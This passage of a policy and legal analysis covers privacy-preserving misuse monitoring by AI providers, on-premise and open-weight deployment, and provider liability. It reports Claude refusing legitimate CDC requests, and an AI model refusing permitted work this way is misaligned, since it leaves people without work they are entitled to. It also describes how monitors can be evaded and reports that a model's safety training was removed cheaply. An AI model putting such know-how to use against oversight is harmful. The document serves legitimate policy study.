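Anthropic lets customers decide separately whether to use customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review. Two banks that both use EFS may therefore have quite different protection, and a client who cares about confidentiality should ask which options its bank has turned on. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud company to store and move the data.

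Anthropic's software can still decrypt a customer's data when the customer manages the encryption key. Software can look for misuse only in text it can decrypt. According to Anthropic's guide to customer-managed keys, the customer creates the key in its own cloud account and Anthropic's systems use it. The cloud company's logs record each use, and the customer can check them for unexpected activity. On Anthropic's own platform, a workspace with such a key must also retain data, according to Anthropic's technical documentation, so a customer can't use the key and also have no data stored.

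On Amazon's Bedrock service and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company rather than Anthropic runs the safeguards, and the data stays in the cloud company's environment. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that customers eligible for EFS keep zero data retention until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS will store all their traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks, without sharing it with the model's developer. The guide describes customer-managed keys and storage as plans, so it seems to predate the public beta.

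### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing also examines related interactions together, but OpenAI receives a signal of its own. For ZDR customers, the content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI is developing another version in which OpenAI stores the content, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have.

When the software identifies a risk, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only the category of misuse and its severity. The customer can investigate using its own records and appeal if OpenAI acts against the account by mistake.

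A signal that consists only of a misuse category and a severity level reveals very little about any one conversation. With 20 categories and five levels, for example, it could have only 100 possible values. But the privacy of the system depends heavily on which categories the provider chooses. If a provider added one for leaking company documents to journalists, the signal could expose a whistleblower even if no one at the provider read the conversation. Customers therefore need to know what the categories are and whether the provider can change them without notice.

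### Verifying what the software does

Customers of both systems have to trust that the monitoring software reveals only what the provider says it does. Gogia thinks such a system is feasible and that verification is the difficult part.

Confidential computing offers a partial solution. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a computer has to decrypt a prompt to run a model on it, and whoever controls the computer could then copy the text. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of the hardware that even the machine's operator can't look into.

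*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains how a customer can check which program is running inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The provider publishes its source code and a fingerprint of the finished program. The hardware signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the running program. Before sending a prompt, the customer's software can check that the certificate matches the published fingerprint. It then encrypts the prompt so that only the program inside the TEE can read it. Public logs of these certificates let auditors check later what ran on a particular day.

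OpenAI introduced its version, Private Inference, at a developer event on 29 September 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). On 25 November, Sam Altman announced a pilot with a small group of customers. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) reports that the product is still in alpha, with no public price, and that OpenAI presents it and Private Safety Processing as two parts of one package for businesses. Private Inference protects a prompt while the model processes it, and Private Safety Processing looks for misuse.

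*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that Apple, Google and Meta already run versions of the underlying technology. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source prototype that uses commercially available TEEs. Its developers tested it with Llama-3 8B, which is evidence that the method works without proprietary hardware, though that model is far smaller than the ones these businesses want to use.

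A provider could use attestation to prove that its monitoring software outputs only a category and a severity. That proof means little unless someone has read the software's code, but publishing the code could help attackers avoid detection. If the code stays secret, attestation shows only that the provider hasn't swapped the program. A reasonable compromise would be to have an independent auditor inspect the code in private.

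Updates create another difficulty, because every change to the program changes its fingerprint. A provider that discovers a new attack will want to update its classifier at once, while a cautious bank may want to inspect the new version first. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, lists software updates among their challenges, along with appeals, incidents and deciding which components to trust.

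Attestation also can't show that a program is free of flaws. Miller describes recent breaches at smaller companies that sell private inference. One company was running a server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At another, an attacker exploited a flaw in software inside the TEE and ran malicious code there. Months earlier, volunteers reviewing that company's software had noticed part of the problem but missed the steps the attacker used. These cases are a good reason for customers to want professional audits as well as certificates, though they don't show that OpenAI's pilot has similar flaws.

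### Clio and patterns across many users

Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in 2024, is a tool for learning about overall patterns in how people use its models. An AI model summarises conversations, leaving out personal details. Software then groups similar summaries and writes a description of each group. Without reading anyone's CV, analysts can see, for example, that many people want help with job applications. Clio leaves out groups that are too small, because describing them might identify someone.

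Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* lists finding new kinds of misuse and attack as one of the company's layers of protection, and Clio's approach suits this well. If a thousand accounts suddenly began writing nearly identical product reviews, they would form a group that an analyst could notice, even if nobody had built a classifier for fake reviews.

Clio is much less useful for finding one dangerous person. The poisoner's questions about garden chemicals would probably end up in a large group about gardening, and Clio wouldn't show a group small enough to isolate them. To act against the fake reviewers, Anthropic would need a way to trace the group back to the accounts, which weakens the privacy that grouping provides. Clio also can't summarise conversations Anthropic has already discarded.

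| System | Who stores the content | Who controls the keys | What reads the content | Who sees a flag | Who decides what to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | Anthropic or the cloud company | Anthropic or the cloud company, unless an eligible customer uses its own key | Classifiers, and approved reviewers if there is a flag | The company operating the safeguards | Anthropic or the cloud company |
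| EFS with every option on | The customer | The customer | Automated systems that Anthropic or the cloud company runs | The customer | The customer investigates, but Anthropic can still enforce its usage policy |
| Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI in a version it is developing | The customer | OpenAI's automated systems | The customer sees the full alert, and OpenAI sees its category and severity | OpenAI decides on enforcement, and the customer can appeal |
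| Private Inference | Depends on the customer's storage arrangement | Depends on the storage arrangement | The model and other approved code inside the TEE | Depends on the safety system | Depends on the safety system |
| Clio | Anthropic | Anthropic | An AI model that writes summaries | Analysts see descriptions of groups | Anthropic |

### How well the systems work

Neither Anthropic's September announcement of EFS nor OpenAI's August announcement of Private Safety Processing gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and Miller links to a white paper from OpenAI and a paper from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sketches a design for running models in TEEs and discusses the main threats to it. It helps in judging whether an intruder could reach the data, but not how much misuse a classifier would catch.

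A provider could estimate its detection rate by simulating attacks through test accounts and counting how many the software flags. False alarms are harder to count, because only the customer can read a flagged conversation and check whether anything was wrong. The provider could ask customers to answer each alert with "real", "false alarm" or "unsure", and the answers would reveal little about the content.

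Asking customers to investigate their own flagged accounts would work well for honest customers. Suppose the software flags 1,000 business accounts. Of these, 950 are innocent, 40 belong to honest companies but are being misused by a thief or rogue employee, and ten belong to companies that are themselves the wrongdoers. If the honest companies investigate perfectly, they clear the 950 and stop the misuse of the 40. But the ten dishonest companies also report false alarms. The provider has then been told that 960 accounts are innocent, and it can't read their conversations to find out which ten are not.

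A provider whose staff don't read customer content could still suspend accounts that repeatedly trigger severe alerts, or ask for evidence about the customer's business, but it would decide with less information than a reviewer has. In the earlier chatbot example, review raised the chance that a flagged user was dangerous from about 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 13. Without this review, a provider needs either a much better classifier or a customer that does the review properly.

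Classifiers may also improve more slowly. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't train classifiers on the conversations it monitors through EFS. This protects customers, but it means a false alarm at one bank won't automatically help the software recognise the same innocent work at another.

### Whose staff read the conversations

These systems can stop a provider's employees from reading a customer's conversations, but software can still read all of them. The Stack points out that EFS still requires customers to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. A law firm that used to have zero data retention and kept no logs of its own would therefore have to create an archive, which its opponents could demand from the firm.

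Someone still has to read some of the conversations. A Safety Case contains no prompts, so the customer's security team has to open the underlying records to find out what happened. This arrangement suits a bank protecting its clients' secrets, but Gogia describes it as moving the work of investigation rather than removing it.

The bank's employees may feel differently. Someone who used the bank's AI system to draft a complaint about a manager, or to ask about a pregnancy, might rather have a stranger at Anthropic read the conversation than a colleague. Good access rules can reduce this risk, for example by letting investigators open only flagged conversations. But monitoring still conflicts with privacy, and the conflict is now between the customer and the people who use its systems.

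Appeals can pressure a customer to disclose content. If OpenAI restricts a bank's account because of a severe cyber alert, the bank may have to explain that it hired a consultant to test its defences. It could send the contract and keep the prompts private, but if OpenAI isn't satisfied, the bank has to either show it the prompts or risk losing access. OpenAI calls sharing voluntary, but a company that depends on the model may have little choice.

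Customer control is weakest when the wrongdoer is an insider who manages the logs. An administrator could delete records, cut off the monitoring software's access, or read the alerts and learn how to avoid them. Anthropic logs each time its reviewers open a conversation under the 30-day rule, and the reviewers can't suppress or alter that log. A customer can do the same by storing its logs where no single employee can change them and sending alerts to someone outside the administrator's team. The provider could also treat a sudden loss of access to the logs as an alert.

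OpenAI's exception for suspected images of child sexual abuse still applies. It is narrow and well justified, but it means customers can't accurately tell their own clients that no one at the provider will ever see anything.

A larger gap is that OpenAI's system doesn't cover ChatGPT's consumer plans, where most of the conversations in the lawsuits over violence took place (The Next Web, *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*). Letting customers investigate wouldn't work on those plans anyway, because the provider would be alerting the person planning the attack. Confidential computing could still keep staff from seeing consumers' unflagged conversations. An OpenAI job advertisement mentions plans for private inference and storage in ChatGPT, so the company may intend to offer consumers some of this protection.

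### Does a signal count as knowledge?

Suppose OpenAI receives a severe violence alert about a user of a household-advice app but doesn't see the conversation. Two days later, the user poisons their spouse. The law hasn't settled whether receiving the alert means OpenAI knew of the danger.

The spouse could argue that a severe alert from OpenAI's own software is a clear warning, especially if OpenAI considers such alerts reliable enough to close accounts. OpenAI could reply that it knew only the alert's category, not who the subscriber was, whom they might hurt or whether they were writing a crime novel. That reply would be stronger against a claim that OpenAI should have warned the spouse than against a claim that it should have contacted the app company or restricted the company's access.

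A court might reasonably ask how often such alerts are right. Ignoring a severe alert looks reckless if half of them are real, but much less so if only one in 1,100 is. A provider's own error rates could therefore become evidence against it, which gives it a reason not to measure or publish them, another version of the problem Arlen identified.

If the signal doesn't count as knowledge, the spouse could argue that OpenAI was negligent in designing a system that its staff can't see into. Under the Learned Hand test, a court would compare the cost of human review with the harm it would prevent. Suppose review would cost $1m a year in wages, cost customers $10m in lost confidentiality, and prevent one $5m injury. A court that counted only the wages would find OpenAI negligent for leaving out the review, but a court that also counted the customers' loss would not.

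Whether a provider has taken reasonable care could also depend on which customer it relies on to investigate. Relying on a bank with trained security staff seems reasonable, but relying on a five-person app company is harder to defend, particularly if the company hasn't replied to several severe alerts from the provider. A provider that can't read the conversation can still ask the customer what happened and suspend the account if nobody answers, so a court may judge the provider mainly on whether it took those steps.

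## What happens when the provider cannot see the deployment

A business that doesn't want its provider to receive any information about its usage can run the model on its own hardware. If the machines are air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks, the provider can't examine prompts, count requests or close an account. It still knows who bought the system, and it may learn of misuse through a licence renewal, an audit, a journalist or a victim. If the model is open-weight, the provider usually doesn't even know who the users are.

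### Frontier models on customers' own machines

Businesses that wanted to keep all their data on site used to have to give up the best models. Google began to change that in April 2025, when Shirodkar (2025), who runs Google Distributed Cloud, announced that the system would run Gemini, Google's leading model, on customers' premises. Customers can choose a connected version or an air-gapped one. The air-gapped version became generally available that August, while the connected one was still in preview (SiliconANGLE, *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption*, 2025). In April 2026, the hosting company Cirrascale started selling Gemini on the same system to businesses and public bodies (StorageNewsletter, *Cirrascale Expands Model Offerings to Include Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud*, 2026).

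OpenAI has installed at least one model this way. In *OpenAI and The Future of Self-Hosted Software*, Grant Miller (2025) describes how engineers hand-carried the parameters of OpenAI's o3 model into an American national laboratory and installed them on an air-gapped supercomputer. Digital Applied (2026) reports that OpenAI and Dell have also agreed to bring Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to customers' data centres. The deal is for businesses that can't send their code to a public cloud, but the model itself may not run on their machines.

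How much the provider can still learn depends mainly on whether the customer's machine is online. An online machine can confirm that the licence is valid and, without sending any prompts, can send telemetry. This is automatic reporting on how the software is running and how much the customer uses it. If the machine is air-gapped, the provider learns something only when the customer renews the licence, asks for an update or reports a fault. Microsoft sells disconnected versions of some older speech and text-analysis tools that work this way. Customers apply for access and download a licence file that expires, and the software records usage on the customer's machine.

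A count of requests reveals only a little about how a customer uses a model. If a 20-person law firm made ten million requests in a month, the provider would have good reason to ask why. But a household-advice app could run on its own server for years without its request totals showing that someone was using it to plan a poisoning.

A provider in this position therefore has to rely on the contract for much of what it would otherwise get from monitoring. Software companies have long reserved the right to audit business customers, mainly to check that they have paid for every copy. To look for misuse, a provider would need a broader clause, such as one giving it access to the customer's logs after a serious incident. Companies usually negotiate large on-premise contracts in private, so outsiders can rarely compare their terms on telemetry, audits or liability. Google does publish some of its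 terms. Under Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, a company that resells the system takes the customer's place in the contract. Google's rights are then against the reseller, which stands between Google and the business that uses the model.

An on-premise contract can also include an indemnity from the customer, with the same weaknesses as in the cloud. The EU's rule on missing safety updates still applies if the provider can supply updates, but under the Product Liability Directive's preamble, the provider isn't liable for updates the customer fails to install. This gives the provider a reason to send fixes and keep proof of delivery, but not to find out how the customer uses the model.

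### How Microsoft investigated without reading content

In 2025, Microsoft used only its own business records to investigate an Israeli military unit. Microsoft ran the computers, but it had promised not to read what the customer stored on them.

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) hired the law firm Covington & Burling and technical consultants to investigate, and noted that its standard terms prohibit this use. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees that the company doesn't access customers' content in such investigations. Microsoft instead examined financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These contained evidence about how much storage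 Israel's defence ministry was using in the Netherlands and about its use of AI services, which supported parts of The Guardian's report. By 25 September, Microsoft had disabled some of the ministry's storage and AI services.

Heavy storage use proves little by itself, since a hospital that keeps medical scans also needs a lot of space. Microsoft's records became useful because The Guardian had described what to look for. Smith acknowledged that some of the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft couldn't access because of its privacy commitments. Business records can therefore help a provider check an accusation, but they are much less likely to reveal misuse that nobody has reported.

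Microsoft could act on what it found because it ran the service. If the unit had run the same software on its own servers, Microsoft could have refused further licences and updates but probably couldn't have switched anything off. Even in the cloud, cutting off access had limited effect. According to Lawfare, Israeli news outlets quoted military officials as saying the unit had expected the decision and backed up its data first. Smith attributed the decision to privacy and Microsoft's terms of service, not liability.

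### Who can verify what the Pentagon does

In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense disagreed over two uses of Claude that Anthropic had no way to detect: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department had been using Claude Gov, a version of the model for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited both uses, but the department wanted permission for all lawful uses. When Anthropic refused to drop the two limits, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, which barred it from sensitive military systems.

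Anthropic could not view the department's prompts, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Software gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the software could not block anything. Once the department had a model, Anthropic could not alter it or shut it down. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

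Anthropic could still ask questions, but this turned out to be risky. One of its executives had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. The department said this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already told the department that the company didn't object to the use. Javadi and colleagues recommend that a provider ask the customer when the provider lacks context, but a provider will hesitate to ask if the customer may treat the question as a threat.

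Two courts have reached different conclusions about Anthropic's control over Claude. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California struck down one designation, partly because Anthropic had no access to the models it had delivered. In September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Department of War can't keep using old versions forever. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a provider may control what its next model refuses without knowing how anyone used the last one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit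 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree.

OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department in February. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that the company's limits are easier to enforce because of where the model runs.

| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | On the department's systems, through partner companies | Only in the cloud |
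| Who runs the safety software | The safeguard records risk scores that Anthropic can't see | OpenAI runs and updates classifiers |
| What the provider's staff do | Respond to the department's feedback and requests | Engineers and safety researchers with security clearance are "in the loop" |
| What the provider can do about a violation | Rely on the contract, since it can't alter or shut down the model | End the contract |

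OpenAI says this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that the department respects the limits. It is certainly better placed to do so than Anthropic was. But the contract allows all lawful purposes and forbids intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. A classifier might recognise a request to analyse someone's movements, but the text may not show whether that person is American or why the department is interested. OpenAI also doesn't explain in its statement who sees flagged requests or what happens next. Amodei, a competitor who had just lost the department's business, called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo.

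Neither company presented its terms as protection against lawsuits. Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance threatens basic rights. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court gave military suppliers a defence against some claims over defective designs. It applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed any danger it knew about and the government didn't. A supplier that never investigates has fewer known dangers to disclose. It isn't clear whether the defence would cover a general-purpose model that the government didn't specify in detail.

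### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model has no list of customers to question. It can see how often people download the model from a public site and what modified versions they post. It may also learn about misuse from researchers, the police or victims. Users may reveal misuse in their own publications, though criminals are less likely to do so. In 2024, for example, Chinese researchers, some from military institutes, published a paper about an intelligence tool they had built on Meta's Llama, although Meta's policy prohibited military use.

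The developer controls what it releases and the terms of the licence. It can sue someone who breaks those terms, if it can find them. It can release a safer version, but it can't make anyone switch or delete the copies they already have.

The EU's Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The exclusion would normally cover a volunteer who posts a model online for free, but not a developer that charges for its model. It also wouldn't cover a developer that requires users' personal data in exchange, unless the data is used only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services.

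An open-weight model may not count as open-source software. The Directive's preamble describes such software as having openly shared source code that people can freely use, modify and redistribute. Meta's licence for Llama 2 restricts how people can use the model, so Meta might not benefit from the exclusion even if a court considered the release non-commercial.

The exclusion doesn't protect a company that builds the free software into a commercial product. Suppose the household-advice company downloads a volunteer's model and sells subscriptions to an app based on it. If a defect in the model injures someone, the victim can hold the app company liable as the product's manufacturer, even though someone else trained the model, but can't hold the volunteer liable. So the company has a reason to test the model and check how subscribers use it, and unlike the volunteer, it can do both. But if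 the company can't pay all the damages, there is no well-funded provider to cover the rest.

When a criminal runs the model at home, no company has built it into a product. If the exclusion applies, the victim has nobody to sue under the Directive and can only sue under national law, where the defendant would probably be the criminal.

### Should a provider that can't see owe less?

One argument is that liability should rest with whoever controls how the model is used. Shavell's analysis supports this, because making a second party pay reduces risk only to the extent that the party can influence what happens. After an air-gapped sale, the customer decides who can use the model, keeps the logs and can dismiss an employee who misuses it. If the provider had to pay for everything the customer did, it would either stop selling private systems or insist on a connection. Hospitals and law firms,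 which have good reasons to want an air-gapped system, would then be unable to buy one.

The opposing argument is that providers choose how to sell their models, so reducing their liability for deployments they can't monitor rewards them for choosing those deployments. Suppose a provider could earn $20m a year from an API or $17m from on-premise sales, before paying for any harm. Misuse would cause $10m of harm through the API and $14m on premises, where the provider can't stop it. If the provider pays for all the harm in both cases, it keeps $10m from the API and $3m from on-premise sales, so it chooses the API. If it owes only a quarter of the on-premise harm, it keeps $13.5m from on-premise sales and chooses them instead, even though they cause $4m more harm and earn $3m less before liability.

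The discount is much less dangerous if on-premise customers have to pay the other three-quarters. Customers who expect to owe $10.5m will pay $10.5m less for the system, so the provider again keeps $3m and prefers the API. This works for banks and large hospitals, but not for customers who don't have the assets to pay a judgment.

Liability for monitored models may also push dangerous users toward unmonitored ones. In the earlier example, monitoring costs a provider $8m a year and stops four harms of $5m each. If the people it blocks download an open-weight model and carry out three of those harms anyway, the provider has spent $8m to prevent one $5m harm. Monitoring has to prevent at least two to be worthwhile. It is unclear how many people would switch, and the number probably depends on the crime. Someone who asks a chatbot about poison on impulse may give up after a refusal, while a professional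 fraud gang will set up its own server.

Holding open-weight developers liable for all misuse would reduce this problem, but it would have serious drawbacks. A developer that gives its model away can't raise the price to cover expected damages, so it would probably stop releasing models or move beyond the court's reach. Researchers and businesses that need privacy would lose access to new models, while copies of the old ones would remain available.

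The stronger position is to judge a provider on what it controlled, including the decision to sell or release a model in a form it couldn't monitor. A provider that sold an air-gapped system to a bank after careful testing would then owe little for a rogue employee's fraud. One that sold the same system to a company with a record of fraud could be liable for negligently enabling more of it. Being unable to monitor the system wouldn't itself protect the provider, because the court would look at what it knew or could have checked before the sale.

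### Substitutes for monitoring

Testing before the sale is most useful against malfunctions. Claude Gov models don't change once the department has them, so their test results stay relevant unless someone changes the instructions or the tools they can use. The department and its cloud suppliers test each new version themselves, which makes the results more credible than the provider's own. But a model can pass every test and still help a user whose harmless-looking request is part of a crime. Open-weight developers also have to consider users modifying the model. In 2023, Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. Developers would therefore learn little about the modified versions that criminals use by testing the original model's refusals.

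Vetting buyers is practical when there are few of them and each spends a lot. *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) describes a Cirrascale machine with eight Nvidia processors. Such a machine is too expensive for most petty criminals. A seller could ask the buyer what it plans to do, check its ownership and refuse to sell to companies that won't answer. But vetting can't predict what a respectable customer will do later. Microsoft knew who its Israeli customer was without knowing how that customer would use its services. Providers also can't vet the users of models that anyone can download.

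A provider can also build limits into the product by training the model to refuse certain requests or issuing a licence that expires unless renewed. Cirrascale's version of Gemini disappears if someone unplugs the machine, which makes it harder to steal but doesn't stop an authorised user from misusing it. Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem. On an air-gapped machine, a mistaken refusal could last until the customer installs a new version, and the provider wouldn't know unless the customer complained.

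The Pentagon case gives customers another reason to be wary of such limits. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was aimed at saboteurs, not at suppliers that openly enforce their contracts. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic, warns that the ruling creates uncertainty for every company that wants to sell to the military. A provider can reduce the risk of an unexpected shutdown by disclosing each limit before the sale and letting the customer test it, but after this ruling, disclosure may not be enough for the Pentagon.

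Logs that stay with the customer preserve evidence without giving the provider a constant view. Claude Gov's risk scores work roughly this way, since software records them but Anthropic can't read them. A contract could require the customer to keep its logs for six months and show them to an independent investigator after a serious injury. A guilty customer will want to delete them, but if it had a duty to keep them, courts could presume that the missing logs would have supported the victim. This would work better against a hospital, which has a reputation and assets to protect, than against a fraudster who plans to disappear. The logs also help mainly after the harm, unless someone at the customer reads them in time.

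Compulsory insurance deals with customers who can't pay damages. Suppose the law required any company that sells an app based on its own copy of a model to carry $5m of cover for injuries. If the household-advice app had a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $5m loss, its expected claims would be $5,000 a year. The insurer could charge less if the company verified its subscribers' identities, and could inspect the company's logs even though the model's developer can't. Insurers would find it hard to set premiums at first because serious harms are rare, and a premium that was much too high would drive out small companies. The requirement wouldn't apply to someone who downloads a model and runs it at home, so a compensation fund paid for by developers or taxpayers might be the only way to pay that person's victims.
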